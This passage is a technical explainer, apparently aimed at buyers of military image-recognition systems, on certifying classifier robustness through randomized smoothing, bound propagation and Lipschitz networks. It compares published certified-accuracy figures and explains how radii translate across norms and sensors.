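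A developer might discard the noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and take the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then certify a radius within which the label changes. The formula's proof relies on the label's share of all the noisy copies. If the developer discards nine copies in ten and a label wins 90 percent of the rest, that share is only 9 percent. In one of the paper's examples, the filter keeps about a third of the copies and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total, as the paper proposes, gives a radius of exactly 0.10. The paper also reports label changes inside the radii that the usual formula gives for a filter released by other researchers. A buyer should therefore ask whether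 the supplier's vote counts include every noisy copy.

Other recent work changes the network's design. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with layers whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, and claims to surpass the leading certified defences. Its evidence does not fully support that claim. Its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 is 56.7 percent, while Salman and colleagues reported 58 percent in 2019, and 63 percent with extra training data. Its ImageNet comparison credits plain smoothing at σ = 0.25 with 48.7 percent at radius 0.25 and nothing at 0.5, although Cohen and colleagues had certified 49 percent at 0.5. The comparison lists the baseline's results at half their proper radii, which exaggerates the improvement.

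### Which classifier holds the guarantee

The certificate covers the vote g, not the network f inside it. If a contractor certifies the vote in the laboratory and then installs the bare network on the drone because one pass is faster than hundreds, the certified radii no longer apply, and an attacker may be able to fool the network with a change far smaller than R. The fielded system has to add noise and count votes for each decision, using the same σ, denoiser and base classifier as in the test.

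Replacing the vote with a faster approximation raises the same problem in a less obvious form. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image in a single pass. It then uses held-out images to calculate how far to lower the predicted vote share so that, with high probability, it does not exceed the true one. When the resulting radius is positive, then with high probability the fast network's answer on the clean image matches the vote and the vote is constant throughout the ball, but the fast network's own answer may still change within the ball. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, and an enemy who designs an image to fool the fast network breaks that assumption.

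The meaning of a radius also depends on when the noise is added. Most image classifiers first standardise the pixel values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues generally added the noise before this step, so their radii apply to the original image. If a supplier adds it afterwards, a reported radius of 1.0 covers changes of only up to about 0.22 in the original image.

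## How does bound propagation prove robustness, and what happens as models grow?

Bound propagation works directly on the network's weights. The tester starts with the full set of images that an attacker may produce and computes limits on the values in each layer in turn, up to the output. If the correct class still leads in the worst case within those limits, no permitted change can alter the label. Unlike randomized smoothing, the calculation involves no sampling, so the certificate has no error probability α, and the supplier can field the network without adding noise or counting votes.

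In most networks, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, and an activation function then adjusts each sum. ReLU, the most common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The tester wants a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin stays above zero over the whole permitted set, the network is robust on that image.

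### Interval bounds and linear bounds

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin is the sum of the hidden units minus 1. At the input (1, 0), both units equal 1, so the margin is 1. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.3.

Interval bound propagation records only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3.
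2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and so does x₁ − x₂. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The margin is at least 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2.

A negative lower bound shows neither that the model is robust nor that an attack exists. In this example, no permitted input has a margin of −0.2, because the first unit falls to 0.4 only when x₂ is −0.3 and the second only when x₂ is +0.3. The interval calculation gives −0.2 because it ignores that both units depend on the same x₂.

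Linear bounds keep that information by carrying formulas instead of numbers. Since both sums are positive over the whole permitted set, the margin is

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1.

The linear formula's smallest value is 0.4, at x₁ = 0.7. This is above zero, so the network is robust on this input. For a general limit ε, intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 4ε and the linear formula gives 1 − 2ε. Intervals can therefore certify any limit below 0.25, and linear bounds any limit below 0.5. The input (0.5, 0) has a margin of zero, so no method could certify a larger limit.

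CROWN, a method from 2018, applies the same idea to networks with many layers. It starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and works backwards, replacing each unit with a linear formula in terms of the previous layer until only the inputs remain. The smallest value of a linear formula over an ℓ∞ box is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here that is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4.

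A ReLU whose sum z can be either negative or positive can't be described by a single line, because its graph bends at zero, so CROWN encloses the graph between two lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line passes through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 (this α is unrelated to the confidence parameter). Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, but some give weaker bounds than others, so a later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that raise the lower bound most.

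### Branch and bound

Even good lines can be too loose to prove robustness. Suppose the hidden units stay the same, but the input is (0, 0) and the margin is 0.8 minus the sum of the two units. With changes of up to 0.3, the sum z entering each ReLU ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, and the ReLU's upper line is 0.5z + 0.3. Adding the two lines shows that the units total at most x₁ + 0.6, which is at most 0.9. The lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so the proof fails.

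Branch and bound splits the permitted set according to the signs of the sums:

- if x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first unit is zero and the second is at most 0.6;
- if x₁ + x₂ is zero or more and x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second unit is zero and the first is at most 0.6;
- if neither is negative, the units total 2x₁, which is at most 0.6.

The margin is at least 0.2 in every case, and the cases cover every permitted input, so the network is robust. When a case fails, the verifier splits it again. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

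The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the optimized lines with branching. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the tool by its developers. The β part builds the sign conditions into the bound calculation, which runs efficiently on a graphics processor (GPU). The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds, and uses a conventional optimization solver on some smaller networks.

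The next year's contest gives an idea of how much branching contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for SuperSimple, which computes optimized linear bounds but never branches. On 186 questions about small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On networks that detect malware, the counts were 120 and 121. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the gap on the collision-avoidance networks.

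In the worst case, branching takes far too long, because a network with n ReLUs of undetermined sign can require 2ⁿ cases, which is over a billion for n = 30. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly whenever it exists would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

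One member of that family is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is zero when the clause holds and 1 when it fails, so a network can add up the failures. More units can detect fractional inputs. For example, a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that determines whether any input makes all these terms zero has solved the 3-SAT problem.

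The theorem rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless all NP problems can be solved quickly, but many individual networks can still be verified in practice. The 2025 contest included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

### Networks designed for certification

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. Developers compute bounds on each batch of images during training and adjust the weights to raise the worst-case margin. Interval bounds are loose, but they work well here because they take little more computation than running the network, and training can move the weights towards values for which the intervals are tight.

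Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers in their benchmark, all trained with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes the loss on attacked images with the worst-case loss from interval bounds. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and stopped after 1,000 seconds on each. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

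| Test set and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided at time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
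| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certification comes with a large loss of accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the table is about half the robust accuracy of the leading RobustBench model. Without attack, the certified model's accuracy is about 57 percent, compared with 94 percent for the RobustBench model.

The first two rows also show how a larger network can look worse only because it is harder to verify. The wide network's certified percentage is 5.8 points lower than the narrow one's, but the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the narrow one 72.6, so a buyer can't tell from these figures which is more robust. Across the six networks, the 2,994 undecided cases took about 35 days of computing time.

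Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this search. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. If the margin is m, an attacker must move the input by at least m/K to bring the margin to zero, so m/K is a certified radius. In the first worked example, the first layer stretches every distance by √2, ReLU never increases a distance, and the final sum stretches distances by at most √2, so K is at most 2. The margin of 1 therefore certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is the true distance to the boundary. Once the developer knows K, each certificate takes a single forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

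The result was exact in that example because the layers happened to fit together well. In an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a huge overestimate. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by nearly that much. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect values without changing any distance. The developer must choose this architecture before training, so a buyer cannot have it added to a finished product.

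### Why looseness and memory grow

Rotations also show why intervals fail in deep networks. Rotating a square by 45 degrees does not change its size, but the smallest upright box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide as the original. Intervals can describe only upright boxes, so ten layers that each rotate this way widen them by a factor of 32, and twenty by a factor of 1,024, although the true set stays the same size. Width has a similar effect, since a single layer that mixes 1,024 values with weights of plus or minus 1/32 can preserve every distance and still widen the intervals by a factor of 32.

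Linear bounds handle rotations exactly and lose accuracy only at ReLUs whose input sign is undetermined. In a deep network, loose bounds in early layers widen the ranges in later ones, which leaves more signs undetermined and loosens the bounds further. A wide network has more units whose signs can be undetermined, so the verifier may have to consider more branches.

Memory becomes a problem because a linear bound needs a coefficient for every pair of linked values. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 3.2 million units in its first layer and takes 150,528 input values. A full table of coefficients between an early layer of that size and the input would occupy about 1.9 terabytes at four bytes per number, while the largest GPU available in the 2025 and 2026 contests had 24 gigabytes of memory. Verifiers can save memory by using the local structure of convolutions, processing units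 in batches or accepting looser bounds for some layers, but these measures make verification slower or less precise.

### What verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered the 2025 contest and one withdrew, leaving seven tools to compete on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A tool solves a case by either proving the property or finding a valid counterexample before the time limit. The results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, show how difficulty varied:

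| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | Fully connected, 30 inputs | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | Convolutional (residual) | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | Convolutional (residual) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
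| ImageNet photographs | VGG16, convolutional | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs conflict with a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 cases on VGG16, even though VGG16 was by far the largest network. This does not show that the tool could certify VGG16 at a limit such as 4/255. The cases ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values, and a small enough change leaves most ReLU signs fixed, which makes the problem almost linear whatever the network's size. A supplier who claims to have verified a network with 138 million parameters therefore needs to state how many values the attacker could change and by how much.

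The organizers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tasks removed images that simple linear bounds could certify, so the low scores reflect hard cases rather than a typical test set. These three tasks also had a short time limit of 100 seconds per case.

In the 2026 competition, 11 teams entered 13 tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won both tracks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular cases, although nearly a third of the regular cases concerned the small sentence classifiers. On CIFAR-100 it solved 160 of 200 cases, up from 129, though the cases may have differed. It solved 38 of 60 cases from the certified-training networks above, a set chosen to include many hard cases. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second in both tracks.

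A buyer can reasonably expect a complete verdict on a small network with few inputs, such as one that advises an aircraft when to turn. The buyer can't assume the same for a camera-based vehicle classifier with millions of parameters. Its supplier would have to plan for verification from the start, using certified training, a small architecture or both.

### Lipschitz networks and smoothing on ImageNet

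Lipschitz-constrained networks have grown much larger in the past three years. Kai Hu and colleagues introduced LiResNet, a Lipschitz-constrained design that they applied to ImageNet, in 2023. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare it with later designs at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14:

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images in training | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
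|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt reaches this size partly because it uses less computation to keep its matrices orthogonal. Earlier designs train ordinary weights and convert them into orthogonal matrices at every step. LipNeXt moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to the next, using a short approximation of the rotation between them, and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. It also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some values to neighbouring positions, because a shift preserves distances exactly.

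The gain in certified accuracy is modest for the increase in size. The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. It certifies 3.6 percentage points more images than the BRONet trained on the same data, but only 0.5 points more than the BRONet trained with extra images. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at an ℓ2 radius of 1, where it certifies 22.4 percent of images and LiResNet certifies 14.2 percent. The figures for the two radii come from separately trained networks, and the one trained for the larger radius labels only 41.0 percent of unattacked images correctly.

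Larger networks also need enough training data. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy without attack from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely. With extra generated images, a 512-million-parameter version reached 55.8 percent certified accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, wider networks kept improving up to the largest tested, but increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise certified accuracy.

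Randomized smoothing scales more simply than bound propagation. Its certification time is proportional to the time a forward pass takes. It doesn't use layer-by-layer bounds, which can loosen, or need to store a table of coefficients. A larger base model can even have larger certified radii if it recognises noisy images more reliably.

This advantage shows in the ImageNet results, where Salman and colleagues used smoothing to certify 56 percent of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Neither of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt networks can match that. One certifies 41.2 percent at the much smaller radius of 0.14, and the other is correct on only 41.0 percent of images even without an attack. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic, and each takes only one pass through the network.

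### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image classifiers, are hard to bound because of attention. An attention layer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, then applies nonlinear functions to the results. A verifier has to enclose each product and nonlinear function between simpler bounds, and the approximation errors accumulate. Hu and colleagues note that there is also no straightforward way to control attention's Lipschitz constant, and LipNeXt does not use attention.

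The vision transformers in the 2025 contest had two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the benchmark's designers replaced the usual normalization step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Although each pixel value could change by only one brightness step, α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 cases undecided. A standard vision transformer for ImageNet has tens of millions of parameters or more, and smoothing, which gives ℓ2 certificates, is more practical at that size.

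Text needs a different threat model because an attacker replaces, deletes or adds whole words instead of adjusting pixel brightness. One approach lists acceptable substitutes for each word and proves that no combination changes the label. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion versions, too many to test one by one. A verifier can instead draw a box around the numerical representations of each word and its substitutes, then propagate all the boxes through the model at once. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to text by randomly masking or replacing words and taking a vote among the model's predictions, which can certify a label against a limited number of changed words.

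The language networks described in both contests are far smaller than a language model. In this task, called safeNLP, a separate large model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box around their lists and asked whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved that it does for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

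Neither a counterexample nor a proof carries over directly to real sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the rewordings that the designers generated, but the verifier never analysed the large model that turns sentences into numbers, so an attacker can write a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

The buyer of a model that generates text first has to decide what must stay the same. Two summaries of an intelligence report can use different words and be equally good, so requiring identical output makes little sense. The designers of safeNLP suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger system. A supplier could certify such a filter against a stated list of word changes, but the certificate would not cover the answers of the language model behind it.

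## How large are certified radii on realistic inputs?

Most published radii are for images from CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet, which developers usually resize to 224 by 224. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent smoothing figures on ImageNet. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) try to cover small and large radii with a single system. The table lists both alongside the 2019 smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues and Lipschitz-constrained networks compared by Hu and colleagues. All radii are ℓ2 distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

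| Test set | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy at each radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, 2019 | 66–77% | 61% at 0.25; 43% at 0.5; 22% at 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, classifier trained on hard noise, 2025 | 75.2% | 69.6% at 0.25; 62.8% at 0.5; 46.6% at 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Cayley, 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% at 0.14; 46.4% at 0.28; 32.1% at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, LipNeXt with extra images, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
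| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 44–67% | 49% at 0.5; 37% at 1.0; 19% at 2.0 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, classifier trained on hard noise, 2025 | 68–79% | 74% at 0.5; 64% at 1.0; 40% at 2.0 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, noise level chosen per image, 2025 | 74.0% | 60.6% at 0.5; 48.0% at 1.0; 17.0% at 2.0 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, LiResNet, 2023 | 19–46% | 35.0% at 0.14; 14.2% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, LipNeXt, 2026 | 41–57% | 41.2% at 0.14; 22.4% at 1.0 |

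A range in the third column means that the radii in that row come from different models or noise levels, so no single product would achieve all of them.

The "hard noise" rows use denoised smoothing with a diffusion model, whose errors can produce an image unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes the classifier fail on such images, then train it on them. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74 percent at radius 0.5 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 65 to 82. In the same comparison, the fine-tuned 2022 method of Carlini and colleagues certifies 68 percent at radius 0.5 and 39 percent at 2.0, which are six points and one point lower. On CIFAR-10, the comparison lists the 2019 method of Salman and colleagues ahead at the smaller radii, with 74.9 percent at 0.25 and 63.4 percent at 0.5.

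Sun and colleagues address the trade-off between small and large radii. Their system uses one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and a second to classify the image with that σ. The first network's certificate gives a radius within which an attacker cannot change the choice of σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and the total error probability is the sum of theirs. The method is valid, but the gain on ImageNet is doubtful. The paper also lists an ordinary denoised classifier with σ fixed at 0.5, which certifies 64.4 percent at radius 0.5 and 52.4 percent at 1.0, beating the new system at both. The new system does better than this classifier at 2.0, where the classifier certifies nothing, but one with σ fixed at 1.0 reaches 24.0 percent there.

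Smoothing's lead over Lipschitz networks on ImageNet also appears at equal radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports certified accuracy of 56.08 percent for a smoothed network at radius 0.14, compared with 35.0 percent for LiResNet, a Lipschitz network. The smoothed network certified 70.06 percent of the images in total, so about a fifth of its certificates guaranteed a wrong label. A supplier who quoted the share of inputs certified instead of certified accuracy would report the higher figure.

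Low certified accuracies also need a baseline for comparison. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 10 percent at any radius. The CIFAR-10 system of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 8.83 percent at a radius of 1.75, which is below that baseline.

The table omits one much higher claim. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures changes in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. It reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls only from 84.3 to 76.1 percent as the radius grows from 0.5 to 3.0, while the accuracy of the best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8 to 29.2 percent. The method uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate how noise affects the output. The resulting radius is only an estimate unless the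 developer proves a limit on the approximation error.

### What a radius looks like in an image

An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by 0.66 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388, so each value changes by 1/388 of the full range. The same change spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, alters each by 4.6 levels.

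| ℓ2 radius | Even change per value, 32×32 image | Even change per value, 224×224 image | Values that can go from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.65 levels | 0.09 levels | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels | 0 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels | 1 |
| 2.0 | 9.2 levels | 1.3 levels | 4 |
| 3.0 | 13.8 levels | 2.0 levels | 9 |

An ordinary image file stores values as whole levels, so an attacker who edits the file can't change a value by 0.66 of a level. Within a radius of 1, the attacker could instead change up to 43 percent of the values in the larger image by one level each. Brightening the whole image by one level has an ℓ2 size of 1.52, which is outside that radius.

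Concentrated changes use up the radius even faster. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1, for an ℓ2 size of 1.73. The largest radius that Hedayatnia and colleagues report on ImageNet is 3.0, at which they certify 29 percent of images. That radius covers turning three of an image's 50,176 pixels from black to white. Doing the same to a 32 by 32 patch has an ℓ2 size of about 55, more than 18 times as large. A radius of 1 covers a uniform change to that patch only if each value moves by no more than about 4.6 levels. Whether protection against such small changes is worthwhile depends on what an enemy can do to the image.

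The way researchers write radii can mislead a buyer, because similar fractions may refer to different norms. Papers on Lipschitz networks often write an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 as 36/255, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is common in work on attacks. Although 8/255 is the smaller number, on a 224 by 224 color image it allows an ℓ2 change 86 times as large as the 36/255 radius.

### Converting one norm into another

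For an image with d values, any change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand bound holds with equality when every value changes by the same amount. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to size r/√d, because an attacker who changes every value by slightly more leaves the ℓ2 ball. The even-change columns in the table above also give the guaranteed ℓ∞ radii, in grey levels.

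Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 weakens the guarantee just as much. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker with a larger ℓ2 limit could change a single value by more than 8/255. Neither conversion can be improved without more information about the model. A supplier who certifies a model in one norm and converts the result to another will therefore often report a very small radius, even if the model is quite robust in the second norm.

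Converting ℓ∞ limits to ℓ2 radii allows a fair comparison between smoothing and bound propagation on CIFAR-10. Covering all perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8 percent at a radius of 0.5, so they certify at least that share at 2/255. This is close to the 66.04 percent that α,β-CROWN proved for a network with certified training. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified about 24 percent at 1.75 in 2019, while bound propagation reaches 35.49 percent at 8/255. Bound propagation works directly with the ℓ∞ limit, so it avoids the loss from conversion.

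On ImageNet, certified radii convert to very small changes per value. Smoothing needs a radius of 1.52 to cover a change of one grey level in every value. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 56 percent of their 100 images at a radius of 1.5 and 40 percent at 2.0, so their certified accuracy at one grey level is between those figures. The leading RobustBench model has 59.68 percent robust accuracy under attacks of four grey levels. Smoothing would need a radius of 6.1 to cover attacks of that size.

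### Dimension barriers for smoothing

In 2020, three groups of researchers, led by Greg Yang, Avrim Blum and Aounon Kumar, showed that changing the kind of noise does not remove the factor of √d that limits ℓ∞ radii.

Suppose the noise on each of an image's d values is independent with standard deviation σ, and an attacker adds ε to every value. The attack moves the sum of the values by dε, but much of the noise cancels out in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of only √d σ. The sum therefore moves by √d ε/σ standard deviations. Once this ratio is more than a few units, a classifier that checks whether the sum is above some threshold can label nearly every noisy copy "tank" before the attack and almost none afterwards. Because the certificate is based only on the vote among noisy copies, it must hold for any classifier with the same vote, including this one. To keep the same ℓ∞ radius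 as d grows, σ must therefore grow in proportion to √d.

Kumar and colleagues proved that for a broad class of independent noise, the largest ℓp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2, where d is the number of input values. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Without assuming independence, Blum and colleagues showed that if noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier, its average squared size on 99 percent of the input values must grow at least in proportion to dε². Yang and colleagues found that smoothing that uses only vote shares cannot give useful certified accuracy against ℓ∞ changes above the order of 1/√d.

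With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 needs σ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on a 224 by 224 image. At σ = 3.2, the typical noise on each value is more than three times the whole range from black to white.

These theorems leave several possibilities open:

- They do not limit ℓ2 certificates in the same way. The formula for the ℓ2 radius does not contain d.
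- They apply to certificates based on the vote alone. A method that uses other facts about the network, as bound propagation does, can certify a larger ℓ∞ radius.
- They limit what smoothing can prove, not how robust the smoothed classifier is.

A sharper camera does not necessarily weaken the guarantee. If doubling the resolution adds only redundant detail, averaging neighbouring pixels makes up for the larger σ, and the certified ℓ∞ radius stays about the same. The barrier is more serious when the extra pixels carry new information that the classifier needs, such as the outline of a distant vehicle, because averaging would blur it.

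### How far certificates fall short of attacks

Cohen and colleagues tested how tight their certificates were by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly labelled image with certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial example at a distance greater than R. They found one within 1.5R for 17 percent of the images and within 2R for 53 percent. The certified radius is therefore at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial example for about half the images. For the rest, the nearest adversarial example may be farther away than 2R, or the attack may have missed a closer one.

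Bound propagation can come closer to an exact answer. For the narrow CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, the α,β-CROWN results bound true robust accuracy between 35.49 and 36.83 percent at 8/255, and between 66.04 and 72.62 percent at 2/255.

The choice of proof can produce a much larger gap. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two noise-based classifiers with the same small transformer design and amount of training. Their accuracies are almost equal, at 81.57 and 81.14 percent. At a radius of 0.05, the standard smoothing proof certifies 75.75 percent for the first, while a proof based on differential privacy certifies 51.65 percent for the second. The paper attributes the higher figure to a tighter certificate, but the models also differ in their noise, so the proof may not explain the whole 24-point gap.

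Weak attacks can produce a similar gap. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a gap of up to 30 points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and attributes it to using only 200 noisy copies for certification. That is plausible, because with σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.15 requires a true vote share above 72.6 percent. Certifying this at α = 0.001 takes an observed share of about 82 percent with 200 copies, but only about 73 percent with 100,000. However, the testers also built their attacks on a different model and transferred them, which is usually a weaker test than attacking the classifier itself. They also used the same number for the attacks' ℓ∞ limit and the certificates' ℓ2 radius, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

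A different kind of gap separates the best certified model from the best attack-tested model. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the RobustBench leader has 84.97 percent empirical robust accuracy, about 22 points above the certified accuracy of Hedayatnia and colleagues. Brau and colleagues write that Lipschitz networks have narrowed the gap between empirical and guaranteed robustness over the past decade, and the rise in certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 61.4 to 81.7 percent since 2021 supports them. But better proofs alone may not close the remaining gap. *LiST* (2026) notes that a rigid Lipschitz constraint often limits what a network can represent and keeps it from producing the large margins that certification needs. A buyer who insists on a certificate may therefore get a model whose robustness is easier to prove but is actually lower.

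### Radii on military sensors

None of the figures above comes from overhead, infrared, radar or sonar imagery. A radius measured on photographs does not apply to those sensors, because their images contain a different number of values and the scale from 0 to 1 has a different meaning.

Suppose an infrared camera produces frames of 640 by 512 pixels with one value each, and the software rescales every frame so that the coldest point is 0 and the hottest is 1. An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over the frame, shifts each pixel by 0.17 percent of the range. That is about 0.09 degrees in a frame that spans 50 degrees, but less than 0.02 degrees in one that spans 10. The same certified radius therefore protects against a physical change five times smaller in the second frame.

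Radar and sonar software often converts signal strength to decibels, a logarithmic scale. If pixel values from 0 to 1 cover 60 decibels, a change of 0.1 multiplies or divides the signal's power by about four. The same change in the certificate's units can therefore be a much larger change in received power for a bright pixel than for a dim one. A buyer of such a system needs certified accuracy measured on data from that system's sensor. The buyer also needs to know at which processing step the radius applies and what it equals in physical units.

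## What do abstention and confidence levels mean as contract terms?

A certified radius from randomized smoothing depends on the model, the sensor data, and two numbers that the tester chooses: how many noisy copies of each image to classify and how much risk of error to accept. If the labels for the copies vary too much, the system abstains instead of giving a label. A contract that specifies only a radius leaves both numbers to the supplier.

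### Choosing a label and certifying a radius

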